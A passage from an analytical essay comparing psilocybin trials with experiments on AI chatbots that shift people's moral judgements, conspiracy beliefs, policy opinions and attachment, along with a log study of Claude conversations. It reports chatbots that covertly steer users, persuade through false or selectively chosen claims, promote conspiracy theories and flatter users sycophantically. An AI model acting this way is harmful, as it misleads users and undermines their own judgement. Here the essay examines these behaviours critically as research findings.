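An experiment on opinions comes closer. *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and "Entactogens"*, a review, reports that people on 100 micrograms of LSD moved further towards the opinions of a comparison group, but only where those opinions were already fairly near their own. If values behave the same way, Helen's therapists might have been able to strengthen a doubt she already had about her career, but they probably could not have persuaded her to give away her savings.

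LSD also made things seem more significant. The morning after each session, the volunteers in the 2021 study answered questions about aberrant salience, the tendency to find special meaning in things that would normally pass unnoticed. Psychiatrists think this tendency contributes to delusions. Scores were higher after LSD and rose most in people who felt the strongest ego dissolution (a correlation of 0.82). Morrin and colleagues associate this sense of significance with dopamine, so the parallels they draw with dopamine and with psychedelics overlap more than their scheme suggests.

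### Knowing what one has taken

People who take 25 milligrams of psilocybin usually know it within an hour or two. Researchers call this functional unblinding, which means that participants work out their treatment from its effects without being told. Rucker and colleagues asked 23 patients in their depression trial to guess which treatment they had received. All 13 who had taken psilocybin guessed correctly, as did 7 of the 10 who had taken the placebo.

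Unblinding can distort results in both groups. People who know they received the drug may expect to change, and people who know they didn't may be disappointed. In Rucker and colleagues' trial, the placebo group hardly improved, and the researchers think this accounts for some of the large gap between the groups. Expectation may even produce part of the psychedelic experience. *Low-dose psilocybin in short-lasting unilateral neuralgiform headache attacks* cites studies in which people reported psychedelic effects from a placebo after experimenters had arranged the surroundings and the participants' expectations to encourage such effects.

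One reanalysis suggests that expectation matters less than this implies. *Assessing expectancy and suggestibility in a trial of escitalopram v. psilocybin* (Szigeti, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed a trial that compared psilocybin therapy with escitalopram, a common antidepressant. It covered 55 patients whose expectations the researchers had recorded before assigning treatments. Patients in the psilocybin group had expected more from psilocybin than those in the escitalopram group had expected from escitalopram. Yet higher expectations were associated with greater improvement only in the escitalopram group. In the psilocybin group, suggestibility before treatment predicted improvement instead.

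Carhart-Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that functional unblinding need not bias a trial. They argue that a depressed person's low expectation of recovery is the sort of belief the drug relaxes, so it is a poor predictor of how the person will end up. They interpret suggestibility as a general sensitivity to one's surroundings, and argue that the drug makes those surroundings matter more. Carhart-Harris also co-authored the reanalysis, so this interpretation of it is not independent.

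The finding is useful, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Only about half of the 55 patients took psilocybin, and a study of a group that small could easily miss a real effect of expectation. The patients also stated their expectations beforehand. Someone with modest hopes may well form high ones during an overwhelming experience on the day, and the earlier questionnaire would miss them. Suggestible patients may truly gain more from a supportive setting, or they may be readier to report the improvement that everyone around them is hoping for. In any case, the study measured depression, which is neither a belief nor a value.

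### Beliefs about reality

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* is the study people most often have in mind when they say that psychedelics change beliefs. The researchers surveyed people before a psychedelic ceremony, then four weeks and six months after it. They combined nine statements into one score for how far a person rejects the view that everything is physical. One statement was that the mind "is just physical/functional properties of the brain", and another was that there are separate realms a person can visit.

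The shift away from physicalism was small to moderate, with a standardised effect size of 0.33 at four weeks and 0.46 at six months. It was larger among the 53 people who had never taken a psychedelic before (0.53 and 0.73). These comparisons include only the 122 of 866 survey participants whom the researchers could follow throughout. People who felt that the ceremony had changed them may have been more willing to keep answering.

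Most people who started as firm materialists had given up that position afterwards. But 37 per cent of firm dualists, who hold that mind and matter are separate, moved to a milder or mixed view. Belief relaxation would predict both shifts, but it would not predict that people with middling views on panpsychism tended to become believers.

The social setting seems to have affected how much people's beliefs changed. In the researchers' statistical model, beliefs changed more in people who had felt emotionally in tune with others at the ceremony, and the strength of this link depended on how inclined they had been beforehand to conform to their peers. Belief in fate also rose at four weeks, but in the group as a whole it had fallen back by six months. The researchers suggest that psychedelic culture, such as books and art about other realms, keeps reinforcing the non-physicalist beliefs but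 supports fatalism less. This would fit the idea that a new belief lasts only if something reinforces it after the drug has worn off.

The ceremonies had no comparison group, so the researchers added the same questions to the trial of psilocybin against escitalopram. Beliefs shifted in the psilocybin group but not in the escitalopram group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.041), which counts a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. An ordinary two-tailed test would have given about 0.08. With about thirty patients in each group, the result offers mild support at most.

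*On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* (Cheung and Yaden, 2024) describes two studies by Nayak and colleagues. In the first, a single psychedelic experience appeared to increase a range of non-physicalist beliefs. But the later study, which followed people over time as they used psilocybin outside the laboratory, found little or no change in metaphysical beliefs. According to its title, people attributed minds to more things afterwards, but their status as atheists or believers did not change.

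Cheung and Yaden attribute the disagreement to method. Unlike the longitudinal study, earlier cross-sectional studies questioned people only once, and people who look back on a powerful experience may well exaggerate how much it changed them. However, the ceremony study also questioned people before and after, so this can't be the whole explanation. Its participants took their drugs at organised ceremonies and seem to have influenced one another. If much of the belief change comes from the group and its culture, ceremonies should change beliefs more than psilocybin taken in a wider mix of circumstances, and both findings could be right. The drug on its own would then do little to change beliefs about reality.

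Even a large shift of this kind would be a change in belief, not in values. Someone who comes to think that trees have minds may or may not start to care about trees.

### Values in the King's College London trial

Pace and Devenot (2021), in *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, found only two peer-reviewed studies, apart from a report on a single person, behind the popular claim that psychedelics make people more liberal and less authoritarian. One was a survey of 893 drug users, in which people who had taken psychedelics held less authoritarian views than people who had used only other drugs. This may be because people who dislike authority are more likely to try psychedelics. The other study had 14 participants, seven of whom received psilocybin.

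Pace and Devenot dispute the claim by listing people who kept or adopted authoritarian views after taking psychedelics, including members of a neo-Nazi group who took LSD together as part of a ritual. They call the drugs "politically pluripotent", meaning that they can amplify whatever politics a person already holds or encounters. These cases show that psychedelics do not reliably make people liberal, but they can't establish that the average effect is zero. Testing that requires giving the drug to one group and withholding it from another.

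Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues did this with values in general. Their 89 healthy volunteers were highly educated and in their mid-thirties on average, and more than a third had taken psilocybin before. Compass Pathways, which makes the drug, paid for the trial. After a group preparation session, the researchers randomly assigned 30 volunteers to 25 milligrams of psilocybin, 30 to 10 milligrams and 29 to a placebo, all in identical-looking capsules. Each volunteer had a chaperone for the day. Five or six hours after the dose, the team checked on the volunteers and discussed their experiences with them.

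The volunteers filled in the Life Changes Inventory a week after the session and again at day 85. Each of its 50 items covers something a person might care about or feel. The volunteers rated how much each had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The average scores at day 85 were as follows.

| Area of change | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg | Clear difference from placebo |
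|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 items | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.47 | Both doses |
| Appreciation for life | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.67 | Both doses |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 | Both doses |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 | Both doses |
| Quest for meaning | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.47 | Both doses |
| Spirituality | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Both doses |
| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 10 mg only |
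| Social and planetary values | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 | Neither |
| Appreciation of death | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.29 | Neither |
| Religiousness | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 | Neither |

The overall difference from placebo was a little under 0.4 of a point at either dose, or less than half a step on the scale. It was slightly larger at day 85 than at day 8, so there is no sign that it was fading. It lasted longer than the brief shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues saw after a ten-minute chat.

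Concern for others and concern with worldly achievement are the clearest examples in the table of values, in the sense of things that guide how a person lives. Self-acceptance is closer to a feeling about oneself, and spirituality is partly a matter of belief. Concern for others rose at both doses. The result for concern with achievement was weaker, though this measure bears most directly on Helen, who stopped putting her career first. At 25 milligrams, the usual dose in therapy trials, volunteers' concern with achievement did not differ clearly from the placebo group's at either time. The day 85 estimate for that dose is compatible with either a modest fall or a slight rise.

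Personality did not differ between the groups at day 8 or day 85. The researchers measured the five traits that psychologists most often use, both before and after the session. Earlier studies of healthy volunteers had found that psilocybin increased openness to experience. High initial openness probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the volunteers in this study and the earlier ones all started out well above average. Values can change without a change in personality. A conscientious accountant who begins to care more about her brother than her career may be just as conscientious in how she treats him.

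### Feelings of boundlessness

On the day of the session, the volunteers also rated their experience. One scale measured "oceanic boundlessness", a pleasant loosening of the sense of self and reality that includes euphoria, spiritual feeling and a sense of unity. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the drug's effect on reported values came through this feeling. For the overall score at day 85, boundlessness accounted for 0.20 and 0.24 of a point in the two dose groups, leaving 0.31 and 0.23 unexplained. It accounted for the whole difference in appreciation for life and in the quest for meaning, but for the whole difference in concern for others only at day 8, not at day 85.

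If this is right, much of the change is non-evidential in a fairly pure form. But the analysis can't establish this, because the researchers randomly assigned the drug but not the feeling, and people who describe their experiences in strong terms may describe their later changes the same way. Among the volunteers who took psilocybin, boundlessness correlated with overall change at 0.51 a week later and 0.31 by day 85.

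Depression research gives further reason for caution. Chmiel and Rybakowski (2026) reviewed 48 studies in *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* and found that mystical or unitive feelings usually went with greater improvement, with some exceptions. In a Swiss treatment programme, relaxation during the session predicted improvement better than mystical experience did. In another study, the strength of mystical experience on psilocybin was unrelated to later improvement, but patients who reported more profound experiences on the placebo improved more, so such an experience and a good outcome can occur together without the drug.

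### How much the questionnaire can show

On the Life Changes Inventory, volunteers judged their own change weeks after the session, with no baseline record of their priorities for comparison. Most of them probably knew whether they had taken psilocybin. Someone who has read that psilocybin makes people kinder, and who remembers an extraordinary day, might sincerely report increased concern for others without treating anyone differently. Researchers developed the questionnaire for people who had come close to death, and nobody has validated it for psychedelics.

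In the same trial, the volunteers also completed scales of empathy and social responsibility before and after the session. The groups did not differ on either scale, although both scales overlap with parts of the inventory on which the groups did differ. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues say that this puts the validity of the inventory in question. The two scales may be too blunt to detect a small change, or may measure something slightly different. The simpler explanation is that the volunteers overestimated how much they had changed.

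The 10-milligram group reported at least as much overall change as the 25-milligram group, even though the larger dose might be expected to do more if the drug changes values. Ten milligrams may already be enough, since it produces pronounced effects. Chmiel and Rybakowski describe a trial of 233 patients in which the intensity of the experience overlapped a good deal between people on 1, 10 and 25 milligrams. Alternatively, the volunteers' answers may have depended mainly on knowing that they had taken psilocybin, which was about equally obvious at both doses. Half of the 10-milligram group had also taken psilocybin before, compared with 37 per cent of the higher-dose group and 24 per cent of the placebo group, and they may have had firmer ideas about what it does.

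The groups were also small. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a margin of about ±0.17 for the difference between the doses, so the trial could have missed a moderate advantage for the higher one. A clear rise with dose would have been good evidence against expectation as the explanation, but without one, both explanations remain open. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues suggest that a future trial use a much lower dose of psilocybin or another drug with noticeable effects as the comparison, to make it harder for participants to tell which group they are in.

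It is also unclear why people's values changed in the direction they did. Volunteers on both doses reported caring more about other people and more about meaning. Everybody in the trial had the same preparation, the same kind of chaperone and the same conversation with the team late in the day. The suggestibility experiments indicate that people may still be unusually responsive to suggestion at that point. The placebo group had the conversation too, but without the drug and with less to talk about. The trial therefore can't show whether the drug itself pushed people towards these values or strengthened a push from the setting. The two-setting trial that Carhart-Harris and colleagues have proposed could do this if it included a measure of values.

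This weakens the comparison with AI, which starts from the premise that psychedelics are known to change people's values. The best trial shows that people who have taken psilocybin *say*, three months later, that they care about somewhat different things. Helen's case offers more evidence than that, because she has cut her hours and rung her brother, and a sceptic could check both. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues' analysis includes no evidence of that kind. To find out whether the volunteers' priorities had changed, and not only their account of themselves, researchers would need to have them rank career, family and the rest before the session and again some months later, then ask someone who lives with them whether their behaviour reflects the new order.

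## Controlled experiments with conversational AI

Chatbot researchers usually ask people the same questions before and after a conversation, whereas volunteers in the King's College London trial had to judge from memory how much they had changed. But most of the researchers' questions are about facts or government policy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked people how immoral they found particular acts. Apart from Rahman and colleagues' ten-minute chats about dilemmas, this is the experiment that comes closest to measuring values.

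### A chatbot that argued towards the middle

Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong each read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. In four conversations the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating, and in the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more.

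The chatbot had instructions to sound neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. To get a stricter rating, it asked about foreseeable harm and the range of people affected. To get a more lenient one, it brought up the offender's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the damage could be undone. These are fair considerations that might reasonably change a person's mind, but each participant heard mainly those on one side.

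Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and then to 6.97. For the acts it did not discuss, the average was 5.40 before and after the conversation and 5.37 at follow-up. These figures come from the 26 people who encountered both kinds of argument. Among all 47 people, the average where the chatbot argued for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

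Regression to the mean could also explain this apparent persuasion in both directions, because the chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. It tried to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5, and picked a direction at random only when the rating was exactly 5. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. For example, someone who gives an act a 9 in a bad mood will probably rate it a little lower next time, whoever they have talked to in between.

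The steady average for the undiscussed acts does not rule it out. The average could have stayed at 5.4 even if high ratings fell and low ones rose. The study's overall "persuasion index" has the same flaw. For the acts the chatbot argued about, the index counted any move in the chatbot's intended direction as a success, and that direction was nearly always towards the middle. For the other acts, rises and falls cancelled out.

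Teng and colleagues address this with a supplementary analysis that splits the undiscussed acts into those rated above 5 and those rated below. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five minutes of conversation, whereas ratings of the acts the chatbot argued about did. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and marginal for leniency (p = 0.045), so the immediate effect remains.

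The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts also fell (p = 0.005). Teng and colleagues count this in their favour, because the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady over the same period. But it also means that the gap between discussed and undiscussed acts was narrowing. The supplement doesn't test how much of the chatbot's effect was left. Such a test would compare ratings from before the conversation with those two weeks later, and set the change against that of undiscussed acts that had started equally high or equally low.

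The paper also describes the effects as strengthening over the two weeks. The standardised effect sizes grew, but ratings just after the conversation did not differ significantly from those at follow-up in either direction, and regression to the mean alone would produce some growth.

Another problem is that people in the control conversations did not discuss the act at all. Thinking about a borderline case for five minutes might soften an extreme rating even without any attempt at persuasion. If the researchers had randomly assigned the direction of persuasion, the chatbot would have urged some people who gave a 7 to go higher, which would have addressed both this problem and regression to the mean.

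Teng and colleagues write of changed moral values, but a rating of one manager's favouritism is a judgement about a single case. Someone who had come to care less about fairness should also judge favouritism more leniently in settings the chatbot never mentioned, but the follow-up used only the original eight acts. The chatbot had a smaller effect on how much punishment people thought the offenders deserved, and by the overall index this effect had disappeared after two weeks. Teng and colleagues also infer that participants did not notice the influence, because they found the chatbot that argued and the one that only chatted about equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence at best, since people can notice that someone is steering them and still like that person.

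### A month with a warmer chatbot

Helen's drug contained no argument about careers, so the nearest parallel would be an experiment that changed how a chatbot behaved without telling it what to argue for. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity as it processed text. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. By multiplying the vector by different amounts, they made five versions of the same model, from most distant to most relationship-seeking.

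They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. In both groups, half the participants talked about emotional and personal matters and half about government policy.

On scales from 0 to 100, people who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot felt more understood than people who used a relationship-avoiding one (by 10.3 points) and sadder when the week's conversations ended (6.0). They relied on the chatbot slightly more (2.7) and were slightly more willing to confide in it (2.5). They saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points, although the average participant still placed it nearer to a tool. They were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future (5.8).

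After a month, the people with the warmer versions also gave AI assistants in general higher ratings for how conscious they seem (by 11.0 points) and for whether they really are conscious and have feelings (by 4.9 points). Most still thought that AI assistants are not conscious.

This is among the clearest cases of non-evidential change in the experiments. Everyone talked to the same underlying model, with its level of warmth assigned at random. The warmer versions talked as if they had feelings and a past, which a user might take as testimony, but the researchers had produced this behavior by increasing a multiplier. It was therefore very poor evidence about whether AI systems in general are conscious.

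More exposure meant more change on only some measures. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week in every group, and faster with the warmer versions. A single session had no detectable effect a month later on whether people thought AI is really conscious or wanted AI companionship. People in the month-long study were twice as likely as those in the single-session study to accept an offer to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within either.

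Other measures levelled off or fell. People's views on whether the chatbot was a friend settled after the first week. The warmer versions began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, but this had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. The feeling of being understood declined in every group. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version rather than the warmest. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a dose-response curve in pharmacology, though we would not expect the largest dose of most drugs to be less habit-forming than a moderate one.

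It is hard to say which part of the chatbot's manner was responsible. Memory, one of the interaction settings that Morrin and colleagues discuss, had surprisingly little effect. Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but this made no difference to how likeable or engaging they found it. Warmth mattered more, but the vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, so users may have been responding to being agreed with. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 to 89 per cent between the extremes of a range slightly wider than the one used in the trials.

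The month produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health, which is a poor result by the test Evans borrowed from William James. It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed, because none of the outcomes measured values. The closest was wanting more AI companionship, but someone could want that without caring less about their friends.

### How much of the persuasion is evidence

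In most other persuasion experiments, the chatbot argues a case. The best-known, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), tested a common view among psychologists that facts do little against conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy emotional needs. The researchers asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory they held and their reasons for it. Some then spent about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to answer those reasons, while others discussed something else with it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, and by 12.3 points more in a repeat of the experiment. Two months later, the effect had not faded among participants in the first experiment.

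The facts that the chatbot presented seem to explain most of the effect. *Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of such a conversation and found that it made little difference whether the chatbot was brief, or whether people knew that it was trying to change their minds. The only version that had no effect was the one in which the chatbot tried to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. In an experiment with 955 participants, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human, so deference to a machine can't be the main explanation.

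*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could reduce conspiracy beliefs when few facts were available. The experiments took place in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, roughly half the earlier effect. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on facts and logic. It more often urged people to wait for information and asked what would change their minds, which is still an appeal to reason. The conversations also reduced belief by about 6 points more than a plain list of the known facts, so something about the exchange mattered beyond the facts themselves. It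 may have been the chance to have one's own doubts answered, or the company of a conversation partner.

The pattern is similar in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults over 707 issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, worked less well than simply telling the model to persuade.

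In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems shifted British participants' opinions further than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. The systems lost their advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited them to short messages at human typing speed, which also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Under this limit, participants rated the AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell nearly twice as far as ratings of how well the AI had understood them.

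Many of the claims were false, which weakens the case that AI persuasion is mostly evidential. In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right when told to use information and 78 per cent otherwise. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

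*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. Each of 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards, had similar effects. Although nine in ten of the theories were false, participants thought the chatbot arguing in favour gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one arguing against.

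The researchers then instructed the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief in the theory by about as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6 points. The increase was smaller partly because the chatbot sometimes abandoned the assignment and argued against the theory. When it did argue in favour, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect, largely by picking true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Something like a third of the persuasion in these arguments had therefore depended on false claims.

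So "information" in these studies covers more than good evidence. By the definition used for Helen and Martin, a belief that rests on invented facts has changed non-evidentially, because the evidence was not good. But unlike a change produced by mood or a drug, this change came from following an argument, and an argument can also reverse it. After a second conversation in which participants learned that the chatbot had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted, belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. In the example of Martin's pay, trust in a source made his new belief hard to shift. These participants changed their minds easily because they learned that the source did not deserve their trust.

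Sheer quantity may also persuade people in a less rational way. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims persuade better. One is that a long list is more likely to contain a point that a given listener finds convincing. Another is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be close to Martin's mistake of counting forty repetitive messages as forty opinions. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

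A chatbot trained to please can change people's attitudes without arguing for a position of its own. Rathje and colleagues state their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which is cited in *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy. Flattery contains no facts, so this finding is easier to reconcile with the studies in which facts persuade people if a sycophantic chatbot also influences people through which information it gives them.

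*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. It treats sycophancy as a bias in the data a person sees. The chatbot offers examples that fit the user's hypothesis, whereas an unbiased source would offer examples that reflect reality. Even if every example is true, a perfectly rational user who doesn't know about the selection would become too confident. In an experiment where people tried to work out a rule behind some numbers, those who used GPT with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average. The effect was small and varied a lot between people, and the experiment only tested number rules.

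On this account, sycophancy and the truthful promotion of conspiracy theories work in much the same way, by selecting evidence. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers chose the direction of persuasion, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes it from the user. Sycophancy would make somebody like Martin, who already half believed that he worked too much, surer of that belief, but it would not explain how he came to half believe it.

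These findings don't apply neatly to values, which fact-checkers can't rate. A chatbot could still change a value partly through facts, for instance by telling Martin what long hours tend to do to a marriage. The conspiracy studies suggest that he would take such facts seriously and would be bad at spotting false or one-sided ones. But argument may have less effect on beliefs that matter more to people. In the 2024 study, belief fell by only about 6 points among people who said that their theory was extremely important to how they understood the world.

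### Trust, and effects beyond the topic

According to REBUS, a psychedelic makes a person easier to change in any direction. Trust plays a roughly similar role in the chatbot experiments. Across the four experiments in which a chatbot argued for or against conspiracy theories, participants who trusted AI more at the outset moved further whichever side the chatbot took, while frequent users of AI moved less. Trust in AI also rose after conversations in both directions, and rose slightly more when the chatbot without safeguards had promoted a theory. A chatbot may therefore make people more receptive to itself. But greater trust in AI is a change in how much weight people give to one source. It does not show that their existing beliefs had loosened, and people who trust AI more may be no more open to other people's opinions.

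Some evidence suggests that beliefs also changed on topics nobody discussed, as one would expect if people's standards for belief had shifted. In the 2024 study, people who had talked about one conspiracy theory also lowered their belief in fifteen others, by about 3 points. Costello and colleagues followed up with their participants after later news events. Two months after the attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on his property. Participants who had been assigned to the debunking conversation about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden from most people, compared with everyone else (an odds ratio of 0.48). But the equivalent preregistered test after Charlie Kirk's death found no effect on beliefs about a shooting at a church, though it did find a small drop in general conspiracy belief. The evidence is mixed,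 and all of it concerns beliefs.

### What is left after months

Studies of AI persuasion now follow participants for longer. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to nearly zero.

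Changes in beliefs about conspiracy theories may have held up so much better over two months because a person who drops a theory about the moon landing rarely hears it defended again, whereas people argue about immigration or tax on the news every week. If so, how long a change lasts depends a good deal on what happens afterwards, as it seemed to for the ceremony participants whose belief in fate rose and then fell back.

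One of the 2026 experiments measured behaviour related to values. People talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, about three times as much as the fundraisers did. Four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Someone who had come to care more about distant children would presumably have given more the second time too, at least when it cost so little, so the AI seems to have increased donations without changing what the donors cared about.

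These studies mostly tested single conversations on a given subject, whereas Martin had hundreds. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect. The study with the longest follow-up measured policy opinions after a brief exposure, and the study with a month of daily conversations measured attachment and beliefs about AI. Testing a case like Martin's would require combining daily conversations with a long follow-up, and measuring values as well.

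### Why the effects cannot be ranked

It is tempting to ask whether a chatbot or a dose of psilocybin changes people more. The experiments differ too much to say.

| Experiment | Exposure | Measure | Last follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Four five-minute conversations, each on a different act | Immorality of that act, 1 to 9 | Two weeks | Up 1.25 or down about 0.5 at once; lasting part uncertain |
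| Kirk and colleagues | About 20 conversations over four weeks | Attachment and beliefs about AI, 0 to 100 | End of the four weeks | 2 to 14 points between warm and cold versions |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | One conversation of about 8 minutes | Belief in a conspiracy theory, 0 to 100 | Two months | Down 12 to 17 points, with no fading |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One conversation per issue, typically 14 minutes | Agreement with a policy, 0 to 100 | Five to ten months | Up 12.9 points, then 1.9 |
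| Psilocybin and values (King's College London) | One dose, with preparation and a chaperone | Self-rated change in 50 areas, −2 to +2 | 85 days | A little under 0.4 above placebo |

Standardised effects, which researchers often use to compare results on different scales, divide each change by how much people in the study varied. They do not help much here, because that variation depends on whom the researchers recruited. The 2024 study reports its fall of 16.8 points as a standardised effect of 1.15, while the 2026 experiment that promoted conspiracy theories reports a smaller change, a rise of 13.6 points, as 1.19. Participants in the 2026 experiment had all picked a theory they were unsure about, so most started near the middle of the scale, and the low variation made the standardised effect larger. The acts in Teng and colleagues' study have the same problem, because the researchers sorted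 them into high and low ratings before measuring the change.

The doses have no common unit either. Therapy trials have a usual dose of psilocybin, but nobody knows whether eight minutes of argument is a large or a small dose of conversation. The effect in the chatbot studies also depends heavily on when it is measured. The political effect was 12.9 points on the same day and 1.9 points the following year, while the psilocybin trial stopped at 85 days.

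Participants' expectations probably distort the chatbot results as well as the psilocybin ones. A participant who has just spent eight minutes hearing arguments that the moon landing was real can guess what the researchers hope to see. Politeness is a less likely explanation for an effect that lasts ten months, but very little of the effect remained by then.

The largest difference is that researchers in most of the AI experiments told the chatbot which opinion to change and then measured that opinion. Psilocybin has no such target, and the inventory covered fifty areas of life, some of which the drug might not affect. A targeted intervention will look stronger than a broad one on the item it targets, even if it matters less in the person's life.

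In this respect, the study by Kirk and colleagues is the most like a drug trial, though it reported smaller numbers and did not study persuasion. They changed the chatbot's general manner without telling it what people should conclude about AI, and found that people still drew conclusions about AI.

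## Records of everyday AI use: scale and training for approval

Outside an experiment, a company sets its chatbot's general manner for all users at once, so Martin's and Helen's cases seem to differ in scale and in whether an optimising agent is involved. The evidence on both differences comes from records of ordinary use and from what companies have disclosed about their training.

### A week of conversations with Claude

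The largest of these records covers Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts during about a week in December 2025. The two lead authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion.

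In reality distortion, the user comes to hold false beliefs. In value-judgement distortion, the user makes judgements that don't reflect their own values, and in action distortion, they act against those values. Researchers can seldom tell a user's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion and looked separately for signs that it had happened.

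| Kind of distortion | What counts as potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a false or doubtful belief, or fails to challenge it | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot | Lower, but above 0.01% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions that depend on values, such as what to tell a partner | Lower, but above 0.01% | 0.018% |

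Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for any given kind of distortion. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all use.

Sharma and colleagues use the term "value judgements" mostly for moral judgements about particular cases. People asked whether a boyfriend was manipulative or whether they had been right in a quarrel, and the chatbot gave a verdict. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Conversations that distorted someone's picture of reality tended to escalate, but those about moral judgement usually stayed at the same level throughout.

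### Why a change like Martin's would not show up

Sharma and colleagues had only single transcripts and could not follow users across conversations, so they could confirm a distorted value judgement only if the user acknowledged it in the same conversation, for instance by saying they regretted having listened. They acknowledge that a distortion can go unnoticed, and compare it to gradually losing oneself in a relationship and realising only years later. Martin is happy with his new priorities, so he would never have told the chatbot that he regretted them.

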